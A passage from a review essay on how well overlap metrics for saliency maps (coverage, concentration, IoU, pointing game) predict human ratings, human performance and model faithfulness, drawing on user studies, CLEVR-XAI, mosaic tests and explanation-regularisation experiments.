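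Mohseni and colleagues also looked for biases in the ratings. They separated maps that mainly missed parts of the object from those that mainly highlighted the background, and fitted a line to error and rating in each group. The line was steeper for omissions (−0.306) than for background highlights (−0.121), and they concluded that people care more about missing evidence than about stray highlights. If so, ratings depend more on coverage than on concentration.

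This conclusion is shaky because the team did not vary the two errors experimentally, and many of the maps that highlighted the background were of small objects. The fitted lines are plotted with error on the vertical axis, so the flatter one may only mean that stray highlights varied less from map to map. Another of the team's findings suggests the opposite: no participant rated any map below 3, even when it marked only one of several animals in the photograph and scored below 0.3 against both references.

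Appearance also seems to affect ratings. Participants rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the overlap scores didn't account for the difference. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), most participants who saw highlighted words in suspected fake reviews disliked the format itself, and one asked for notes explaining why each highlight was relevant, which better coverage would not have provided.

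A metric that predicts ratings on one dataset may also fail to predict them on another. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested seven metrics for explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The metric for how varied these explanations are correlated negatively with ratings on one dataset and positively on another. None of the seven metrics measures overlap with marked evidence, but a result from 100 photographs of cats and dogs could be just as specific to its dataset.

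### Training a model to predict ratings

Researchers can also train a model to predict human ratings instead of testing a formula against them. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called PASTA in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators. The ratings cover 1,000 images from four datasets and 20 explanation methods, including some that list concepts instead of drawing a map. Five annotators answered six questions about each explanation.

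To score a saliency map, PASTA lays it over the image and passes the result to a pretrained vision-language model, which turns it into a list of numbers. A small network takes those numbers and the class label and predicts the most common of the five ratings. The PASTA-score doesn't use a box or an outline, so it doesn't measure coverage or concentration. The training and test data share no images or explanation methods, so the test shows how well the network handles methods it hasn't seen.

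For each question, the table compares the best of four versions of the network with a single human annotator. The figures are rank correlations with the most common rating.

| Question about the explanation | PASTA-score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent with how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
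| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a large change to the image? | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The human figures are a generous ceiling, because each annotator's own rating helped determine the most common rating. Even so, the network falls well short of them, with a typical error of about one point on a five-point scale for the first question.

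Kazmierczak and colleagues call the ratings "preferences", but annotators rated explanations rather than choosing between them. A higher rating still implies a preference, however. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.50 means that the network orders about two in three pairs of explanations the same way people do, compared with half by chance. Most of those pairs would involve different images, so the correlation doesn't show how often the network would pick the map people prefer for a given image.

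The team used the network to select the highest-scoring map for each image from 13 methods. FullGrad produced the selected map for nearly half the images. The experiment used the PASTA-score in place of human judges, so we don't know whether people would have chosen the same maps.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also adjusted an explanation method to raise its PASTA-score. When they optimised for the score alone, one map began to highlight irrelevant areas and leave out relevant ones, although its score rose from 4.13 to 4.32. They noticed that the score favours large heatmaps, which would tend to reward coverage over concentration. The optimised maps still didn't fill the object, and they take this as a sign that overlap with an outline may be an inadequate measure of quality. This is weak evidence, because the maps were optimised for an imperfect predictor.

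### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to find out whether attributions help people predict a model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then guessed its answers for seven new images without any maps. The usefulness of a method is

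utility = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

The experiment had three tasks. In one, a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In another, participants had to work out how a classifier separated two families of leaves. The third used two species of fox that a classifier often confused. The results over all three rounds were:

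| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

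Colin and colleagues did not calculate overlap with human evidence, but the husky task shows how an overlap score could mislead. The maps were useful because they revealed that the classifier relied on the background. An accurate map of that classifier would concentrate little on the animal, so a metric based on boxes around the animals would give low scores to the maps people learned most from. The same metric might work well for a classifier that did rely on the animals.

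The metric they did test was faithfulness, measured by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Its relationship with usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Such correlations can change a lot when one method is left out. In the same table, usefulness on the husky task correlates at about 0.18 with usefulness on the leaf task across all six methods, but at about −0.69 without gradient × input.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help people unless they also know which ear shape leads the model to predict which fox. In support of this, maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. Coverage and concentration measure only location, so they can't detect this problem.

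Two earlier experiments also had discouraging results. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model, and they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that people learned about some features a network was sensitive to from saliency maps, but the maps helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images.

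### Working with the model

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested overlap metrics against people's accuracy when working with a classifier. Participants saw an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Of the 320 lay users in the main study, 161 worked with ImageNet, which has 1,000 everyday categories, and 159 with Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds.

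Each person answered 30 scored questions and saw one type of explanation throughout:

- no explanation beyond the classifier's confidence
- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation (EP) map, which searches for a limited set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence as high as possible
- a salient-object map, from a separate network that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
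- nearest neighbours, the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier found most similar

For each dataset, the researchers used 150 natural images that the classifier got right, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The first two columns of results below show mean accuracy per user over all three kinds, and the other columns cover natural images only.

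| Explanation | ImageNet, all | Dogs, all | ImageNet, label right / wrong | Dogs, label right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% | 85.62% / 60.80% | 75.14% / 41.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% | 89.14% / 59.38% | 77.85% / 39.47% |
| EP | 73.85% | 56.67% | 86.67% / 60.31% | 79.03% / 32.48% |
| Salient object | 72.06% | 61.67% | 83.77% / 60.42% | 71.17% / 46.18% |
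| Nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% | 89.28% / 63.33% | 79.56% / 33.01% |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the salient-object maps, and the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly from one another. On the dog images, people with EP maps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people with no explanation. This may be because both explanations made people more willing to accept the classifier's label (last column), which helped when the label was right but hurt more when it was wrong.

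The classifier was wrong on two thirds of these images, far more often than in normal use, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for natural images to match the original datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy was 80.79% for the classifier alone, 84.79% for people who saw only its confidence, and 88.77% for people with the best heatmap. On the dogs, the classifier alone reached 81.14%. People with heatmaps or confidence scores did worse, while people with nearest neighbours reached 82.88%.

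Heatmaps therefore look nearly useless on ImageNet before reweighting and useful after it. Easy images make up about three quarters of the reweighted total. On the easy images that the classifier got right, accuracy rose from 92% with confidence alone to 98% with Grad-CAM and 97% with EP. Some of the benefit may come from people accepting more labels from a classifier that is usually right. An earlier study with over 1,500 participants, described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice even when the advice was wrong.

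Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six shown nearest neighbours gave 138 correct answers out of 180 (76.67%), and the five shown Grad-CAM gave 102 out of 150 (68.00%). The difference falls just short of statistical significance in a simple test (p ≈ 0.08).

To test the metrics, the team took the 150 natural images in each dataset that the classifier got right and scored the maps against boxes around the objects. They then correlated each image's score with the accuracy of the people who saw that map:

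| Maps | IoU | Localisation (IoU above 0.5) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM, dogs; EP, both datasets | all between −0.12 and 0.07 | | |

People often made the right decision even when a map's IoU was below 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these metrics correlate poorly with how well people and the classifier perform together.

Their data do not show that any metric strongly predicts accuracy, but the test is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Only about two people saw each map, so an image's measured accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. If the images' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, even a metric that predicted them perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured accuracies. The observed correlation of 0.22 would then correspond to a correlation of roughly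 0.36 with the true accuracies.

A bigger problem is that the classifier was right on every image, so anyone who accepted every label would have perfect accuracy. The correlations therefore show whether well-placed maps make people accept correct labels, but not whether they help people catch mistakes. There is reason to doubt that they would, since Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right.

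### Other evidence on performance

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) showed 62 people only the pixels of a face photograph that an attribution method ranked highest, starting at 5% of the image and rising to 60%. Participants had to say whether the face was happy or angry. They were most accurate with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then plain gradients. The classifier's accuracy on the same partial images didn't produce a clear ranking of the methods.

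A comparison of three methods is weak evidence for the title's claim that the two kinds of metric "are not correlated". The automatic metric was the classifier's performance on partial images, which doesn't involve the evidence people consider relevant, so the experiment doesn't directly test coverage or concentration. The human task was also unusual because participants weren't judging the classifier's answer. A method that happened to preserve the outline of a mouth would help them even if the classifier had used something else.

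Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or made it worse. They usually helped people judge the AI only when it was wrong, and judge the image only when the AI was right. A metric that gives each map one score can't predict both patterns.

Müller writes that metrics comparing explanations with human-selected areas typically disagree with the results of user studies, but cites only two publications for this, including Nguyen and colleagues' study. People's ratings of explanations do not consistently predict performance. In one experiment in the review, maps that people rated highly improved performance and maps with low ratings reduced it. Elsewhere, which of two explanation types did better depended on whether researchers asked for opinions or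 measured performance.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting pictures of products did better with explainable AI than with AI that gave no reasons, and took no longer. But *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations helped people no more than the model's prediction alone. Neither result shows whether explanations with higher coverage or concentration would have helped more.

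### Varying coverage and concentration separately

The most direct test would be to edit the highlights, changing coverage and concentration separately, and measure how people respond. A limited search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no user study that did this. Müller's review wouldn't include such a study, because it excludes highlights that don't come from a real network.

The closest result in the review is from an experiment with chess players. One kind of saliency map helped them choose moves, while two others made their choices worse because they marked too few or too many positions. This fits the idea that both omissions and stray highlights do harm, but the three methods that produced the maps may have differed in other ways.

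Other experiments in the review compared normal maps with ones that highlighted areas people considered irrelevant, and found surprisingly little difference. For example, people who estimated ages from photographs of faces were equally accurate with either. In another case, well-placed maps did harm because people agreed with the AI whether it was right or wrong. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) collected comments from people who used AI to check statements about contracts. About a tenth of the comments concerned irrelevant or misleading highlights, which confused some readers but may have helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

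For the film review, where people marked four words, a test of both properties could use these highlights:

| | Concentration 1/2 | Concentration 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage 1/4 | *dull*, *lit* | *dull* |
| Coverage 1 | the four marked words and four others | the four marked words |

The four versions highlight two, one, eight and four words. These numbers have to differ within a single text, because the ratio of the two scores fixes how many words are highlighted. That number may itself affect people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2018 experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. Researchers could keep the number of highlighted words constant by using texts with different amounts of marked evidence, but then the texts would differ. A convincing experiment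 would probably need both designs.

### Metrics for auditing a model

Defenders of overlap metrics can reply that the metrics have purposes other than helping users. An auditor can use low concentration to find images where a classifier may rely on the background. For that, the metric only has to put suspicious images at the top of the list, even if the maps wouldn't improve anyone's ratings or decisions.

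Scoring explanations automatically can also cost less than asking people to rate them. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) lists scalability and reproducibility among the advantages of evaluation without people, although it warns that such metrics have limited value until we know how they relate to human ones. Mohseni and colleagues add that researchers can reuse a set of marks for every new model, while each new kind of explanation may need new ratings. The saving is sometimes small, though, since Colin and colleagues could test one method on one task with people for about $50.

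The user studies support the case for auditing, but only for some faults. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped participants most when the classifier relied on the background, and Müller reaches a similar conclusion about models that use areas other than the intended ones. In one experiment in Müller's review, maps gave people a more realistic view of models that had learned a false association, but not of models with mislabelled training data or partly reset weights. In another experiment, Grad-CAM helped people spot a model's reliance on an artefact, but people using Integrated Gradients did no better than chance.

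An audit also needs maps that depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data, much like the output of an edge detector. If such a map fell on the object, concentration would be high whether the classifier was sound or faulty.

A metric that fails to predict user benefit may still be useful for auditing, as its defenders say, but it needs to be tested for that purpose on models with known faults. Suppose a classifier relies on the background in 50 of 1,000 images, and an auditor checks the 100 images with the lowest concentration scores. A random 100 would include about five of the 50. If the auditor finds 30, the metric is useful for auditing, regardless of what people think of the maps.

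## What agreement with human evidence shows about the model

An auditor who finds an image with low concentration still has to work out whether the classifier or the saliency map is at fault. Researchers who use the same scores to rank explanation methods often skip this step. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. People marked the evidence that is relevant to the right answer.
2. The model used that evidence to reach its answer.
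3. A faithful explanation highlights the evidence the model used.
4. Therefore, a faithful explanation will match the marks, and one that doesn't match them is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 1 can be false because annotators leave evidence out. Premise 2 is harder to defend because it is a claim about how the model works, which is what researchers wanted the explanation to reveal.

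Even if all three premises are true, a map that matches the marks isn't necessarily faithful. The salient-object maps in Nguyen and colleagues' user study did not depend on the classifier, and such a map can closely match a box drawn around an object.

### A classifier that uses the background

Arras and colleagues mention earlier findings that image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach and can label a lush, hilly landscape "herd of sheep" when it contains no sheep.

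Suppose a classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects grass, and people have marked the cow in a photograph. A map that faithfully highlights only the grass scores 0 on both coverage and concentration, while a map that highlights exactly the cow scores 1 on both. A researcher who used these scores to choose between the methods that produced the maps would choose the one that misrepresents what the classifier relies on.

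A low score can come from the model or from the explanation method. Suppose the classifier relies on the background in 10% of images. Suppose also that the method produces a wrong map for an independently chosen 10% of images, and that a wrong map always highlights the region the classifier ignored.

| Classifier used | Map | Share of images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | right | 81% | high |
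| object | wrong | 9% | low |
| background | right | 9% | low |
| background | wrong | 1% | high |

The classifier causes half of the low scores, and the explanation method causes the other half. If the method were wrong for only 1% of images, the classifier would cause about 92% of the low scores. An auditor needs to know how reliable the method is to interpret a low score, and a researcher comparing methods needs to know how often the model uses the marked evidence, but the score measures neither.

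### A reading test without the questions

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers shouldn't use human marks to compare attribution methods quantitatively, because a neural network may not reach its decisions the way people do.

To support this, Ju and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about documents. The model got 65.7% of the questions right. When they replaced the questions with blanks, it kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, and 68.4% of the time when that answer had been right. In most cases where the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1. People would normally consider the question essential, but a faithful explanation of many of these answers might give it little weight.

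The experiment doesn't quite show that the model ignored the questions. In the paper's example, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", so a person could also guess that the question is about the author's attitude. The model may use the question when it has one and still be able to answer without it, just as a classifier may need only one of the words *dull* and *flat*. Still, the result gives good reason not to assume that a model uses the evidence people would.

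Ju and colleagues reasonably accept that agreement with human marks has some value. Many attribution methods don't use these marks, so if their scores resemble the marks, the model's reasoning is a plausible source of the resemblance. But the resemblance can also come from the input, since an attribution map that works like an edge detector can highlight objects simply because they have edges.

Ju and colleagues also object to faithfulness tests that delete or alter the highest-ranked words. They scored three attribution methods on sentences from film reviews and varied how they altered the words. In the last column, they replaced the *unimportant* words with blank padding instead. Higher scores are better throughout:

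| Attribution method | Delete words | Replace words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (deletes one word at a time) | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg (replaces a word with likely alternatives) | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE (pads the rest of the sentence) | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the version of the test that most resembles how it calculates scores. Ju and colleagues conclude that these tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, rather than how faithful either one is. I think that is slightly overstated, since the tests do record how the real model responds to a particular change. But because the ranking of methods reverses depending on the type of change, it doesn't show which method is more faithful in general.

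### Measuring agreement and fidelity on the same maps

In July 2026, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, compared agreement with human boxes and fidelity for the same methods. Their measure of fidelity, the Explainability-Performance Coefficient (EPC), removes the lowest-ranked k% of an input and then, separately, removes everything else:

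EPC(k) = (k/100) × (accuracy without the lowest k% − accuracy with only the lowest k%) / (accuracy on full inputs)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 on full images, 0.81 on the top-ranked 10% of pixels alone, and 0.09 on the other 90% alone. Then EPC(90) is 0.90 × (0.81 − 0.09) / 0.90, or 0.72. For a perfect explanation, EPC(90) would be 0.90, because the top 10% would preserve all the accuracy and the rest would preserve none. The EPC score is the area under the EPC curve across all values of k, divided by the area for a perfect explanation. It can exceed 1 if removing irrelevant parts makes the model more accurate.

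Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested five methods on 100 photographs with MobileNet, a small image classifier. They removed pixels by blurring them or setting them to a constant value. They scored agreement with people as the share of the top-ranked 1% of pixels that fell inside a box around the object, which measures concentration.

| Method | EPC score, blurred | EPC score, constant | Share inside the box |
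|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Linear Integrated Gradients (a one-step version) | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| LRP | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

With blurring, the EPC fidelity scores and the shares inside the box rank the methods almost identically, with only the top two swapped. Oliva and Lago-Fernández take this as strong evidence that the EPC score measures something meaningful. When pixels are replaced with a constant value instead, Grad-CAM moves from last place to first. They explain that replacing scattered pixels with a constant creates artificial edges that confuse the classifier, which penalises methods that pick out individual pixels. That may well be right, but the EPC score still agrees with the human boxes only when pixels are removed by blurring.

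They also compared four methods' word rankings with a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. The methods with higher EPC scores agreed better with the ratings. But two of the four methods were equivalent, and with only three distinct methods, ranking them by EPC score and by agreement with the ratings would give the same order by chance one time in six.

Agreement and fidelity came apart on individual images. For four photographs, Oliva and Lago-Fernández kept only the top 1% of pixels and recorded the classifier's confidence in the right answer:

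| Photograph | Method | Share inside the box | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachutist, blue sky | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.96 |
| Parachutist, grey sky | Integrated Gradients | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.01 |
| Building at sunset | Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Dog on grass | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.72 |

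In both parachute photographs, Grad-CAM highlighted only the sky, so its concentration was 0 in both, but only the blue sky was enough for the classifier to predict "parachute"; the grey sky was not. In the sunset photograph, the two maps agreed with the box equally well, but Grad-CAM had selected a patch of orange sky inside the box that did not help the classifier. For the dog, the map with lower concentration preserved more of the classifier's confidence because it included grass.

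These are four chosen examples, and they show what was enough for the classifier rather than what it normally uses. In the blue sky example, the pixels from either map were enough. If "keeping only" the top pixels meant blurring the others, as in the main comparison, the classifier still had a rough picture of the whole scene. Even so, the examples are hard to reconcile with using a box as the standard for a faithful map.

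### CLEVR-XAI, where the designers chose the evidence

One response to these problems is to build a task that gives the model few alternative cues to use. In 2020, Arras and colleagues did this with CLEVR-XAI, the dataset of coloured shapes they used to test relevance mass accuracy. All 10,000 pictures have the same plain grey background, so a model can't learn to answer from the background. The software that drew the objects also recorded exactly which pixels belong to each one, so nobody had to mark them by hand.

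The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparing or locating objects. For a simple question, the target region is either the object it asks about or all the objects in the picture. For complex questions, where several objects can matter, Arras and colleagues made four targets, ranging from the objects the question singles out to every object in the picture.

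They trained a network on separate pictures of the same kind. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored explanations only for correct answers. The average relevance mass accuracies (the soft version of concentration) for five of the methods were:

| Method | Object in the question | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
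| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Results for complex questions were similar. With the strictest target, LRP scored 0.82 and Integrated Gradients 0.67.

Scoring maps against both all the objects in a picture and only the object the question is about helps to rule out maps that merely trace objects. Such a map could score close to 1 on all the objects, but it would be the same for every question about a picture. Each picture has at least three objects, so the map would put on average no more than about a third of its attribution on the right one, assuming each object was equally likely to be the target. Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradient to keep only positive signals, scored 0.58 on the single object, so its maps must have depended on the question.

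Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, which scrambled the model's weights or its training labels, while Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambling a model is too far removed from explaining a real prediction. Even so, the results don't necessarily conflict, because a map could change with the question and still reflect little of what the model has learned.

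CLEVR-XAI makes it more plausible that the model used the marked evidence, but doesn't guarantee it. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may have to check other objects and rule them out. It could also use an object's shadow to work out its shape, and Arras and colleagues note that their target regions leave shadows out. They checked questions about colour separately, since only the object itself shows its colour. The scores hardly changed, at 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, which suggests that the network used the object for other questions too, though it may also have used the objects around it.

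The scores still depended on the model's confidence. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a confidence above 0.99999, LRP's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90. They suggest that a less certain network may use evidence from several objects, in which case a faithful map would highlight those objects too and score lower.

Arras and colleagues ranked each method using the settings that scored highest on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline image in the pictures' average colour, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. Nobody can tune a method this way on an ordinary task, where the right region is unknown. The ranking also may not hold for other tasks. Grad-CAM was the worst method in this table, but generally the best of the seven that Saporta and colleagues tested on chest X-rays.

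### Mosaics of several photographs

Mosaic tests use real photographs and make a weaker assumption about what the model used. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built on an earlier measure called the Focus score. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class, such as "tabby cat", and two from other classes, such as "sports car". The Focus score is the share of positive attribution for the target class that falls on the target photographs:

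Focus = (positive attribution on the cat photographs) / (positive attribution on the whole mosaic)

A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.5. If the cat photographs receive 60 units of positive attribution and the car photographs receive 40, the score is 0.6.

If the classifier recognises a cat partly from the sofa it is lying on, a faithful map highlights the sofa. That map would lose points if it were scored against a box around the cat, but it doesn't in a mosaic, because the sofa is in the cat photograph. The mosaic test assumes only that most of the evidence for "cat" is in the photographs of cats, but it can't distinguish a map of the cat from a map of the sofa.

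The assumption can still fail if one of the car photographs also contains a sofa. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter version by Rao and colleagues, who gave the network a separate output for each photograph in the mosaic. The other photographs could not affect that output, so any attribution to them is an error in the explanation method.

Fresz and colleagues also added measures that use negative attribution, which should fall on the photographs from other classes. They call one of these "sensitivity (recall)":

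sensitivity = (positive attribution on the cat photographs) / (all attribution on the cat photographs, ignoring signs)

Sensitivity here doesn't measure coverage, because a map whose only positive pixel is on one cat would score 1 while leaving out almost everything in the cat photographs.

CLEVR-XAI and mosaics can show that a method makes mistakes. A good result on these tests is less conclusive, because an auditor has to assume that the method works equally well on a different model applied to ordinary photographs.

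### Checking models instead of explanations

In *Explanation Alignment* (2024), Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan kept the explanation method fixed and compared models, the reverse of the usual comparison. They averaged IoU and pointing game results over a whole dataset to find models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons.

They tested this on two pairs of models with known faults. For the first pair, they added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. One model learned from pictures in which the colour revealed the digit, and the other from pictures with random colours. The second pair classified whether people in photographs were smiling. One learned from photographs in which smiling went with black hair rather than blond, by a ratio of 100 to 1, and the other from balanced photographs. The human evidence was the digit for the first pair and the mouth for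 the second.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy with it removed | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits, colours reveal the answer | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiles, balanced hair colours | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% |
| Smiles, biased hair colours | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% |

On test images that still contained the shortcut, the faulty models were slightly more accurate than the sound ones, so ordinary testing would have favoured them. The pointing game clearly distinguished the two groups without anyone having to guess that the shortcut was a coloured square or hair colour. Accuracy on images without the shortcut confirms that the faulty models relied on it, but measuring this requires knowing what to remove.

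A further experiment shows how much a model's score depends on which parts of the face are marked. Bang and colleagues trained three more smile classifiers on balanced photographs, all with an accuracy of 92% or 93%. The highest-scoring pixel was on the mouth in 84.0% of photographs for one model, 39.0% for another and 0.2% for the third, where it was usually on the nose. Judged by the mouth alone, the third model would look almost as bad as the model that used hair colour. Bang and colleagues could tell them apart because they also had outlines of the nose, eyes, skin and hair. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it is not enough to identify a bias.

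Bang and colleagues' largest experiment covered 195 ImageNet classifiers. There were no known faults to detect, and the aim was to find out how the scores behave. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could use for 150 of the models. Transformers, which divide an image into patches, scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the blocky gradient maps that transformers produce, and warn against comparing scores between the two types. IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.902). Some accurate models scored low and some inaccurate ones scored high, and the scores did not predict how well a model adapted to a new image dataset when given one example per class.

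An audit like this assumes that the marks include all the legitimate evidence, and that the explanation method is about equally accurate for every model compared. Bang and colleagues say that averaging over many images allows for one-off errors in the maps. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the method systematically produces worse maps for one type of model.

### Training a model to match the marks

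Bang and colleagues also suggest using these scores in training, so that models learn to rely on the evidence people consider relevant. A higher score after training could mean that the model now uses different evidence, or only that its explanation has changed.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this by training sentiment classifiers with explanation regularisation, which adds a penalty to the classification loss, as Faruqui and Dubey did with chest X-rays. Here the penalty, called the explanation loss, measures how far an attribution is from the human marks.

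They trained the model with one attribution method and then examined it with others. If the model really relied more on the marked words, the other attributions should have moved towards those words too.

The table shows the percentage of pairs of one marked and one unmarked word in which the marked word scored higher. Random scores would give 50. One classifier was trained with top-layer attention, which uses the attention weights in the network's last layer. Another was trained with attention rollout, which combines the weights from every layer, and its explanation loss had to stay close to the lowest achievable value.

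| Attribution used to examine the model | Ordinary training | Trained with top-layer attention | Trained with rollout, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI (tracks how layers mix words) | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX (traces each word through the network) | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

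Training with top-layer attention more than doubled the score for top-layer attention and barely changed most of the other scores. When Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer, only the last layer's attention had moved towards the words people had marked. This is possible because the network has already mixed information between words by the last layer, so its attention can fall on *dull* while the information it picks up there came from *but*.

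Rollout and input × gradient involve the whole network, so they are harder to satisfy this way. With ordinary settings, training with them had little effect even on their own scores, because the classifier mostly kept incurring the penalty. Only the strict limit changed every attribution, which is much better evidence that the model had come to rely on the marked words.

But it also made the model a worse classifier. On film reviews from a different source than the training data, F1 averaged 91.0 over 15 training runs with ordinary training and 89.6 with rollout under the strict limit. With input × gradient under the same limit, it averaged 75.8 and varied widely between runs. Training with top-layer attention, which hardly affected the other attributions, raised the average to 93.1. Earlier researchers had credited such improvements to the model relying more on the marked words, but these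 results suggest another cause.

Ferreira and colleagues used one pretrained model and only sentiment tasks, and their training marks came from Carton and colleagues' algorithm rather than from people asked to mark evidence. A model trained on more complete marks might lose less accuracy. Still, their comparison shows that a developer should not score a model only with the attribution method used to train it. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train and to score their chest X-ray classifiers, so their scores can't show whether the classifiers came to use different parts of the X-rays.
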